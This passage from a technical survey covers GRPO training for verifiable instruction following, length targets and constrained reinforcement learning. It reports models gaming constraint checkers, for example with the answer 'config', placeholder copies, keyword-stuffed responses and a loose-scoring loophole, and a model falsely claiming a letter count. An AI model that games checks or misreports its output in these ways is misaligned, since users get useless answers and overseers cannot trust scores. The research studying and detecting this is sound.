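| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 | – | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight outputs, a single violation gets seven times the weight of each satisfying output, and a single satisfying output gets seven times the weight of each violation. The table uses the population standard deviation. Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives −2.47 and +0.35 in the first row.

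The sum in the last column peaks when half the outputs pass. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, under a simplifying approximation, that the gradient is also largest at that point. When one output in eight violates a constraint, the sum is a third lower than at the peak. It would be 56% lower without the division by the standard deviation.

With these weights, a checker error can heavily penalize a correct output. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may put the sentence in bold, and a simple text comparison then fails because of the added asterisks. If the other seven outputs use plain text, the bold one gets a weight of −2.65 even though it follows the instruction. More samples do not average this error out, because the checker rejects the bold version every time.

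IFEval therefore also has a loose score. It repeats the check after removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, and every combination of these, and accepts the output if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score from 76.89% to 79.30%. But, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the loose score can wrongly accept a response that exceeds a word limit, because the response may pass once its first line is removed. In training, a model could learn to exploit this by moving surplus words into the first line. It is better to correct the checking program and test it on awkward outputs before training.

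### When every output violates the constraint

With a binary reward, a group of eight outputs that all fail provides no training signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens, so the share of such groups needs separate monitoring. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every output failed and a model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't prove that the missing signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model fails completely on more problems anyway.

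How often a model can produce a passing output depends on the prompts. In *VerIF* (2025), two models did over 20% better on IFEval with 64 attempts per prompt than with one, so training often had a passing output to reinforce. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used harder prompts, and its seven-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a passing response in 64 attempts for only about 40% of them.

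One remedy is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample replacements, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes as the approach of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. If a model satisfies a constraint 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a success, so it takes about 13 groups, or 104 outputs, to find one that does. A group of 64 contains a success 47% of the time but requires eight times as many outputs. Neither approach helps if the model never succeeds, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no way of choosing prompts can create a gradient in that case either.

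Another remedy is to stop comparing outputs with their group. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), a failure gets a fixed negative advantage even when every output in its group fails. On average, the updates from such groups raise the probability that at least one output in a group will pass. But such penalties may have ruined the letter-count models. For loose constraints, it seems safer to set the penalty to zero when no output passes, as Xu and colleagues did.

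Rewarding each satisfied constraint separately gives a training signal much more often than rewarding only outputs that satisfy them all. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the model satisfies each independently 60% of the time. Only 7.8% of outputs meet all five, so with an all-or-nothing reward, 52% of groups of eight outputs have identical scores and give no signal. If the reward is the number of satisfied constraints, only about 0.02% of groups have identical scores.

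However, partial credit helps only with constraints that some outputs satisfy. If one of the five constraints requires ten palindromes and no output contains them, that constraint adds zero to every score and doesn't affect the advantages. The average reward can then rise as the model improves on the other four, even if it never attempts the palindromes.

Grading each constraint can help here, because an output with six palindromes then scores higher than one with two. The drawback, as described earlier, is that near misses become worth optimising. Very small differences in reward are also a problem, because GRPO software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that once the rewards' spread is smaller than this constant, the advantages shrink towards zero.

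Choosing easier prompts prevents the problem. Guo and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model answer each prompt eight times and kept the prompt if between one and four answers passed. If more than four passed, they added constraints and tried again. After five rounds, 7,324 prompts were in this range and 10,772 had no passing answer. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 83.73% on IFEval when trained on the selected prompts, compared with 79.11% when trained without this filter.

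Generating the data took about 25 hours on eight H800 GPUs, and the filter discards some useful prompts. A prompt with a 10% pass rate fails all eight trials 43% of the time, and then looks the same as a prompt with contradictory constraints. Difficulty also depends on the model that answered the trial prompts, which would explain why the smaller model failed 64 times in a row on so many prompts. Filtering again during training would keep the difficulty up to date but require more sampling. If training never returns to the harder prompts, the constraints the model most needs to learn may be missing from its data.

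### Passing the check without answering the request

Even a perfect checker for "use exactly four bullet points" accepts four empty ones. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from an over-optimised model. The prompt asked how a flower shop should price its plants to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned the price.

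GPT-4.1 rated responses from 1 to 10 against the request without its constraints. On both IFEval and IFBench, it gave higher ratings to the responses from before training, although the trained model satisfied more constraints. Training also lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. A Qwen model trained the same way, but without the usual prior training as an assistant, satisfied 53.7% of IFBench prompts and scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

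Current models have the same problem. In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench with and without the constraints (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*). All the models they compared answered the requests well without a constraint, but adding one lowered the quality of the answers. The drop was largest for the models that satisfied the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality on one explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench compliance alone, so this response would count as a success.

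Part of this drop is unavoidable. One IFBench constraint tells the model to repeat the request without answering it, so an obedient response has to score badly as an answer. But Yoon and colleagues found that training also lowered quality. Using the data from Pyatkin and colleagues, they trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. Average compliance rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model already passed before training. The constraint can't explain that loss, because the model had already satisfied it with a better answer.

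The responses also became shorter. When a prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with unusual bullet markers, the trained model listed the four words after the markers and defined none of them. When asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, it answered "config". The original model had already satisfied this constraint with a proper explanation.

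Quality fell most on word-level constraints, where the models had performed worst before training. Group normalisation may contribute to this, though Yoon and colleagues didn't test that explanation. If seven outputs answer the question but break the rule, and an eighth passes by having almost no content, the eighth gets a normalised reward of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

### Adding quality to the reward

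Pyatkin and colleagues propose combining the checker with a reward model trained on human preferences. If V is the checker's reward and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7,
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or less,
- V if V is zero or negative.

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth 1 point, a good response that passes gets 2, a poor response that passes gets 0.5, and any response that fails gets 0, so a poor response that passes still scores higher than an excellent one that narrowly fails. With five constraints each worth 1 point, a poor response that meets all five gets 4.5, while a good response that meets three gets 4.

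| Tülu 3, eight billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovers most of the lost quality, but it keeps less than half of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the IFEval and IFBench results as slightly lower, which understates the loss on unseen constraints. The Tülu 3 team had found that adding reward-model scores made training noisier and worsened results on grade-school mathematics. For those problems, the checker already compares the final answer with the correct one, so a quality score can add less.

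Yoon and colleagues avoid a separate reward model. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y|x, c) = log p(c|x, y) + log p(y|x) − log p(c|x).

The last term is the same for every response. The checker stands in for the first term on the right, which represents whether the response satisfies the constraint. The usual reward leaves out the second term, which measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone. The model from before training can estimate this second term.

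Rewarding this likelihood directly leads to another exploit, because repetitive text is very predictable. Their method, called CALIF, therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it. The average log-probability per token of each response, given only the request, sets the lower and upper limits. During training:

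- Below the lower limit, a response gets only the checker's reward.
- Between the limits, it gets an extra 0.1 if the checker's reward is positive.
- Above the upper limit, it gets zero.

The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show what each part does:

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
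| Checker and unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF preserves quality but keeps only about a third of the gain in compliance. Losing the rest may not matter, since some of the extra passes under the checker-only reward were responses like "config". Across all five configurations, on prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with the checker alone. This comparison slightly favours CALIF, because it produced fewer new passes, probably on easier constraints. Stronger evidence comes from three other benchmarks with broader grading criteria, where CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons and checker-only training did so in 14.

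Yoon and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.001 to 1 and found that quality held up across that range. Group normalisation may explain why a bonus of 0.001 is enough. If all eight outputs pass and four of them get the bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the bonus, as long as the constant in the denominator is negligible. A small bonus matters much less in groups with both passes and failures, so it works mainly as a tie-breaker between passing outputs.

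A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute because it limits every change to the model, including the useful ones. At β = 0.05, the smallest model kept its original quality, but its compliance rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

### Detecting exploits with trip wires

Quality scores show that something has gone wrong but not how the model is exploiting the checker. Guo and colleagues monitor these exploits with "trip wires", prompts that invite known shortcuts. One is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model that copies the placeholder passes a check for paired brackets without writing a title. A separate program looks for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trip-wire prompts for which the program finds at least one of these shortcuts.

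The trip wires never affect the reward, because a model trained to avoid them could learn to evade detection instead of giving real answers. They detect only the patterns the researchers thought of, so a low hack rate doesn't rule out new exploits.

When the reward came only from programs, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. To reduce it, Guo and colleagues added IntentCheck, in which a language model judges whether the response does what the user wanted. A response earned a reward only if it passed both IntentCheck and all the constraint checks. This lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A version trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best model trained with it scored 87.43%, so a higher benchmark score can come from worse behaviour.

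Unlike the reward from Pyatkin and colleagues, this one doesn't let compliance make up for a useless answer. It also makes successes rarer, so it depends more on the difficulty filter to avoid groups in which every output fails.

### Constraints judged by another model

A short program can't check whether a response follows an instruction such as "use a friendly tone", so a language model has to judge it. Guo and colleagues turn each such constraint into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Replacing the checklist with one question lowered the IFEval score from 83.73% to 79.48%. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion lowered the IFEval score to 81.89% and the average on 12 general benchmarks to 64.70, below the 66.95 from before training. The smaller judge still reduced exploitation considerably.

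Judges also make mistakes that a program would not. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare pairs of responses from CALIF and checker-only training, showing each pair in both orders. In 213 of 1,500 comparisons, it either called a tie or changed its preference with the order. Their quality ratings are also flawed, because the prompt they took from Pyatkin and colleagues has the judge rate how well the response meets the constraints, but the judge is shown the request without them.

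A judge can also accept a false claim. In one example from *Tulu 3*, the user wanted the letter e to appear 14 times. The model gave a pen's length and added that "the letter 'e' appears 14 times", but it appears 15 times. A judge that doesn't count carefully might believe the claim and accept a response that a program would reject.

A judge is slower than a program as a source of reward and doesn't necessarily give better results. For Tülu 3, Yoon and colleagues replaced CALIF's likelihood bonus with a quality bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge. Quality rose slightly, from 5.23 to 5.43, but compliance fell from 29.78% to 26.89%. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training for constraints that need judgement and verifiable rewards for those that a program can check.

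## Length targets for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Longer working tends to make the answer more accurate but takes more compute, so a user may want to set the length. A length target is another counting constraint that is easy to check. Unlike with a target for the number of bullet points, a program can usually also test whether the final answer is right.

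### Rewards for an exact or maximum length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics questions. They ended each prompt with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which they drew at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward is

r = c − α|t − n|,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the target, n is the output's length and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses its target by 100 tokens gets 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, and one that misses by 1,000 gets 0.70. The target itself makes no difference to these figures, although it would if the penalty were the relative error, |t − n|/t:

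| Target | Length | Reward, absolute error | Relative error | Reward, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 0.97 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 3,900 | 0.97 | 2.5% | 0.975 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 0.70 | 500% | −4.00 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.70 | 25% | 0.75 |

Absolute error suits a computing budget, since each extra token takes about the same amount of compute. Relative error is closer to what a reader means by "about 200 words", but it needs a cap, or short targets will dominate training.

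The reward also treats a 100-token deviation from the target as equal to a loss of three percentage points of accuracy. Suppose the target is 512 tokens, and the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly at that length and a 70% chance at 2,048 tokens. The expected reward is 0.20 for the short output and 0.70 − 0.46 = 0.24 for the long one, so the model does slightly better by ignoring the target.

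This exchange rate applies only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are right, only the length term varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels α. The model then trains on length alone, and a small α does not weaken the update. The same happens if all the answers are wrong, so training reinforces wrong answers that meet the length target.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained this model, L1-Exact, for 700 steps. They then trained it for another 120 steps to respect a maximum, which produced L1-Max. The second reward is

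r = c × clip(α(t − n) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α, a correct answer at the limit gets 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens over gets 0.2, and one that is 1,000 tokens under gets 0.8. Wrong answers always get zero.

Each extra token lowers the reward by 0.0003, whether the answer is under or over the limit. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,500 tokens receive rewards of 0.80 and 0.65 if the limit is 2,000, and 0.65 and 0.50 if it is 1,500. The difference is 0.15 in both cases, so a group of these two answers produces the same update for either limit. The limit affects the update only when the group also contains wrong answers or when clipping applies, which requires an output at least 1,667 tokens over or under the limit. L1-Max probably learned to respect limits mainly from its earlier training on exact targets, which continued for some of the prompts.

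Aggarwal and Welleck say that a gradual penalty is necessary for gradients to propagate. REINFORCE doesn't need a gradual penalty for that, because it never differentiates the reward. But with a hard cutoff, a group in which every output is too long would give no training signal.

### Accuracy and deviation from the target

L1's accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the length of its output. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, L1-Exact solved 12.3% of the problems when asked for 1,024 tokens and 22.5% in the main evaluation, which presumably used a longer budget. A version of the same starting model trained without length targets solved 25.4%. Across all the mathematics tests, L1-Exact was about one percentage point behind that version, and L1-Max matched it.

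The earlier method, S1, cuts the reasoning off at the budget, or adds the word "Wait" if the model stops too soon. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, partly because S1 often stops the model in the middle of an argument. L1 also did well against models that don't write long reasoning. L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four mathematics tests with about 816 tokens per answer, while GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with about 840.

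In one problem about complex numbers, the model had to add 104,976 and 186,624. With a target of 512 tokens, it wrote 391,600 for the sum and got the final answer wrong. With 3,600 tokens, it got 291,600, checked the square root and answered correctly. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

Aggarwal and Welleck describe L1's length control as precise, with an error of about 3% on mathematics. But this is the error of the average length, so outputs that are too long cancel those that are too short. If half the outputs have 800 tokens and half have 1,200, the average misses a target of 1,000 by 0%, although every output misses it by 20%. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), which doesn't cancel, was 18%:

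| Test | Error of the average length | RMSE | Error of the average, 500 more steps | RMSE, 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The extra 500 steps nearly halved the RMSE on mathematics but hardly changed the error of the average. They also slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets, probably because the model could no longer overrun on hard problems. The errors on general knowledge questions, which give the model little to reason about, occurred mostly at high targets.

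### Dividing the penalty or the loss by length

"Normalising by length" can mean two things. The letter-count penalty divided the violation score by length, which changes the outputs' rewards. Standard GRPO divides each output's loss by its length, which changes how strongly the reward acts on each token but not the reward itself.

REINFORCE weights each token by the advantage A of its output. Averaging over the output's n tokens changes this weight to A/n. If two outputs violate a constraint and both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token output and −0.001 in a 1,000-token output, so training discourages each token of the longer output one-tenth as much.

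We can compare the two kinds of division on a group of four outputs. Two satisfy a constraint (violation score 0) and two violate it (violation score 1). Each pair has one output of 100 tokens and one of 1,000.

| Output | Advantage if the score is divided by length | Weight per token if the loss is divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies, 100 tokens | +0.65 | +0.01 |
| Satisfies, 1,000 tokens | +0.65 | +0.001 |
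| Violates, 100 tokens | −1.72 | −0.01 |
| Violates, 1,000 tokens | +0.42 | −0.001 |

Dividing the score by output length gives the long violator a positive advantage, because its penalty is then below the group's average. Dividing the loss by length instead keeps the sign of every advantage correct but shrinks the gradient from both long outputs.

Training can favour long failures even with the correct signs. For example, a model might choose between three complete outputs with a softmax. The average reward is 0.1, so the advantage is 0.9 for the correct output and −0.1 for the wrong ones. The table gives the average change in each output's logit for a step of size 1.

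| Output | Probability | Change, loss not divided | Change, loss divided by length (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 10% | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 80% | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 10% | −0.01 | +0.06 |

After the division, the long wrong output's logit rises. The baseline no longer cancels, because dividing it by n makes it depend on the output's length.

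### Length bias in GRPO

Liu and colleagues identified this effect in GRPO, where dividing by length favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. They also found the effect in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

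Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens. They compared it with GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Outputs grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but mostly stopped under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its overall accuracy was similar. Liu and colleagues conclude that some of the growth often taken as a sign of better reasoning comes from the loss function. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by length.

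*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gave the same explanation and tested part of it without GRPO. Fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and that it matters more in GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of tokens. But balanced advantages don't remove the bias. In the example with three outputs, the advantages average zero and the long wrong output still gains. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), switching to the version without the bias didn't change the performance trends. This fits Liu and colleagues' results, which improved mainly length, not accuracy.

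With a length target, GRPO's standard averaging makes training discourage overrunning less than stopping early. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens, and two correct answers have 100 and 1,900. Both miss by 900 and get the same reward of 0.73, but each token in the long answer gets one nineteenth of the weight of a token in the short one. If the target is meant as a budget, training should instead discourage overrunning more.

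### Averaging over tokens and penalising overlong outputs

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, add up the loss over all the tokens in a group and divide by their total number, so every token counts equally. They had noticed that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repetition, which the per-sequence average barely penalised. For the group of four outputs, with a maximum of 2,000 tokens, the three methods give the violators these weights (multiplied by the group size):

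| Loss average | Per token, 100-token violator | Per token, 1,000-token violator | Whole output, 100 tokens | Whole output, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per sequence (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Per token (DAPO) | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.18 | −1.8 |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |

Within a group, the per-token average and the constant differ only in scale, but across groups, the per-token average shrinks the update for prompts with long outputs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses the per-token average for a model that switches between brief and long reasoning. The per-sequence average would have weakened learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

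DAPO also changes what happens to outputs that hit the maximum length. Normally the software cuts them off and marks them wrong, which penalizes sound reasoning for being long. Yu and colleagues first tried leaving these outputs out of the loss. They then added a soft penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens, falls linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens and stays there. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length gets −1.5. Unlike L1's target, this limit is the same for every prompt and isn't stated in it.

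They added their changes one at a time to a model with 32 billion parameters and measured its score on the 2024 AIME:

| Change added | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without changes | 30 |
| Leave out cut-off outputs | 36 |
| Looser upper limit on probability increases | 38 |
| Soft length penalty | 41 |
| Per-token average | 42 |
| Replace groups with identical rewards | 50 |

The two ways of handling overlong outputs together added nine points, while the per-token average added only one. Yu and colleagues keep the per-token average because it made training more stable and the growth in output length healthier. Each gain also depends on the order in which they added the changes.

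These length measures did not help in *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on CountDown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target number. Leaving out cut-off outputs produced the longest responses, since nothing discouraged long responses any more. The soft penalty produced the shortest and seemed to limit exploration, which may be due to its settings. The penalty covered 2,048 tokens, and if that interval ended at the experiment's usual maximum of 3,072, the penalty began at 1,024, whereas in DAPO it affects only the last fifth of the permitted length.

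Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a length penalty worked no better than interrupting the model when its reasoning ran too long. They interrupt it by inserting a sentence beginning "Okay, time is up", after which the model has to answer. This enforces the limit directly, much as constrained decoding enforces a format.

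### What each average costs in variance

A long output's gradient is a sum of many noisy terms, so the gradient's variance grows with the output's length. He and colleagues found that the variance was roughly proportional to length in a test on 128 answers to one mathematics question. Dividing each output's gradient by its length therefore reduces the influence of the noisiest outputs.

If the variance is V per token and the outputs are independent, the ratio of the gradient's standard deviation to its mean is proportional to

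- 1/√(Σ 1/nᵢ) for the per-sequence average,
- √(Σ nᵢ)/G for the per-token average and for the constant.

For the group of four outputs, these come to 6.7 and 11.7. The per-token average and the constant are 74% noisier than the per-sequence average, and would need about three times as many samples to match it. The difference disappears if all the outputs have the same length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as a tradeoff that reduces bias but increases variance.

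He and colleagues propose a method called VL Norm, meant to avoid both problems. It weights each output by 1/n and then rescales the weights to add up to a constant, so the update no longer shrinks as outputs grow. They call this unbiased, but their proof assumes that the expected gradient is the same for outputs of every length. That assumption fails when wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, which is the case Liu and colleagues worry about. Within a group, VL Norm's weights have the same proportions as GRPO's, so it still penalizes long wrong answers too lightly.

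### Comparisons of the three averages

He and colleagues compared the averages on Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters, keeping the division by the standard deviation in every case. The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint.

| Loss average | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | 81.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
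| Per token | 80.0% | 80.4% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| Constant | 78.1% | 79.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| VL Norm | 84.7% | 82.1% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

On CountDown, where outputs often exceeded the maximum length, the per-sequence average beat the per-token average and the constant. On mathematics, the three were within 0.7 points of each other. In these experiments, noise seems to have done more harm than length bias.

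Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, see a different problem with the per-token average. If eight right answers have 500 tokens each and eight wrong ones have 1,000, the wrong answers get two thirds of the total weight, which Huang and colleagues call a bias. However, the exact REINFORCE gradient has the same proportions, because a longer output's log-probability has more terms. Liu and colleagues therefore use "bias" to mean a departure from the exact gradient, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean an unequal balance between right and wrong answers.

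Their remedy averages over tokens separately among the right and the wrong answers, and then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems. Averaged over the four combinations, accuracy on six tests was:

| Loss average | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Per token | 42.1% | 38.4% |
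| Balanced | 42.2% | 40.2% |

The best checkpoints hardly differ, but performance had fallen the most with the per-token average by the end of training. Huang and colleagues also report that the per-token average suits one model, whose outputs vary widely in length, and the per-sequence average suits the other, whose wrong answers are much longer than its right ones. The evidence for this is weak, because on one of the two training sets the per-token average had the slightly better best checkpoint for both models.

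Khatri and colleagues ran the largest comparison, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test a range of design choices. For an eight-billion-parameter model, they got the best results by averaging over the tokens of each prompt's group and then weighting prompts equally. But they conclude that the choice of average mostly affects how quickly a model improves and has little effect on its final accuracy. Numerical precision and the type of loss mattered more.

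These comparisons all measure accuracy on problems where length is a side effect. None involves training with a length limit, where the outputs that violate it are always longer than the others. The per-sequence average then weakens the penalty on those violations, so the per-token average or a constant seems safer despite the extra noise.

### How well models meet word counts

Recent tests suggest that language models handle short lengths well and long ones less reliably. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave eight models word limits on 28 topics. Most responses came close to limits of 50 to 200 words, but with a limit of 1,000 words, the average length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because all of these averages are within the limit, they show differences in how models interpret a maximum rather than errors in counting words.

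*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models met story length targets reasonably accurately below about 10,000 tokens but fell short of longer ones. The exception was the eight-billion-parameter LongWriter. Some of the models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. The LIFEBench benchmark has 10,800 instructions that ask for a length equal to, at most or at least a target. It originally counted words or characters. *Length Value Model* (2026) adapts it to count tokens and notes that the new scores are not comparable with the original ones. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, reports LIFEBench's relative deviation alongside a score from another benchmark that penalizes short outputs more than long ones. A model trained with L1's absolute penalty could do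 well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Even an exact word count depends on how the checker defines a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), an October test of thirteen models with six phrasings of the same request, counts each piece of text between spaces as a word, including headings and formatting marks. By that rule, a list of ten one-word items has twenty words if each item starts with a hyphen and a space. A model trained with this checker would learn to count the hyphens as words even if the user doesn't.

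## Balancing several constraints at once

A length target already competes with accuracy, and every further constraint adds another weight to choose. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) showed how quickly these weights become hard to choose. At the games company Ubisoft, they trained a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. The character also had to stay out of lava and keep enough energy, each 99% of the time. They first gave each kind of violation a fixed penalty and tried seven sizes, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward.

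With only the marker constraint, all seven penalties met the requirement, and many of the agents also reached the goal reliably. With the marker and lava constraints, only two of 49 penalty combinations met both requirements and reached the goal reliably, and with all three constraints, none of 343 did. Roy and colleagues therefore let the designer limit how often violations may happen and let training find the weights.

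### Multipliers that follow the violation rate

Let J be the model's average task reward, Cₖ its violation rate for constraint k, and dₖ the limit on that rate. The aim is to maximise J while keeping every Cₖ at or below dₖ. The Lagrangian combines these into one function:

L = J − Σ λₖ(Cₖ − dₖ), with every λₖ ≥ 0.

Training maximises L over the model's weights and minimises it over the multipliers λₖ. For a fixed model that exceeds limit k, Cₖ − dₖ is positive, so raising λₖ lowers L without bound. If the model meets every limit, L is lowest when all multipliers are zero, where it equals J. The best model under this rule is therefore the one with the highest task reward among those that meet all the limits, which is the solution to the original problem.

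The derivative of L with respect to λₖ is −(Cₖ − dₖ), so a descent step with learning rate η gives

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − dₖ)).

If the limit is 5%, the current violation rate is 20% and the step size η is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.015. It keeps rising until the rate falls to 5%. The limits are constants, so they drop out of the model's own update. This leaves a reward of r − Σ λₖcₖ for each output, where cₖ is the cost of violating constraint k and λₖ is its multiplier, and REINFORCE can use this reward directly. Roy and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also learns to predict future rewards and costs.

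The limits are easy to set because each cost is an indicator, equal to 1 if the violation happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of an indicator is a frequency, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" becomes d = 0.01. With arbitrary costs, designers may first have to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of values is normal. Reinforcement learning often gives later steps less weight, which changes the scale of the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step weights in a long episode add up to about 10, so a rate of 1% becomes a total of about 0.1. Roy and colleagues avoid this by taking a plain average over recent steps.

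A low violation rate per step can still mean that many episodes contain a violation. For example, if each step has an independent 1% chance of violating a constraint, about 63% of 100-step episodes will contain at least one violation. Like any binary reward, a violation indicator also doesn't measure how severe a violation is.

### Impossible limits and softmax weights

A multiplier never stops growing if the model can't meet the constraint's limit, and it comes down slowly. With a limit of 1%, a single update can raise the multiplier by up to 0.99η but lower it by at most 0.01η. A model that takes a long time to learn to satisfy a constraint may therefore face a large penalty long after it has succeeded.

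Roy and colleagues bound the multipliers with a softmax. Each constraint has a parameter zₖ, the task has a parameter z₀, and the weights are

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ)).

The task gets the remaining weight, so all the weights add up to 1. With one constraint and z₀ = 0, raising z from 3 to 10 only moves the constraint's weight from 0.95 to 0.99995. One experiment tested this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replacing the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Training stayed stable with the softmax, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the reward predictions diverged and performance collapsed.

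A drawback of the softmax is that the constraints can leave too little weight for the task. If five constraints each have z = 3, the task's weight is about 1%. In the experiments, the agent met each of five limits when trained on one at a time. When trained on all five together, it met the limits but never learned to reach the goal. Similarly, a role labeller can avoid duplicate roles by assigning no roles at all.

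| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Too little energy | 1% |
| Goal reached (added later) | at least 99% |

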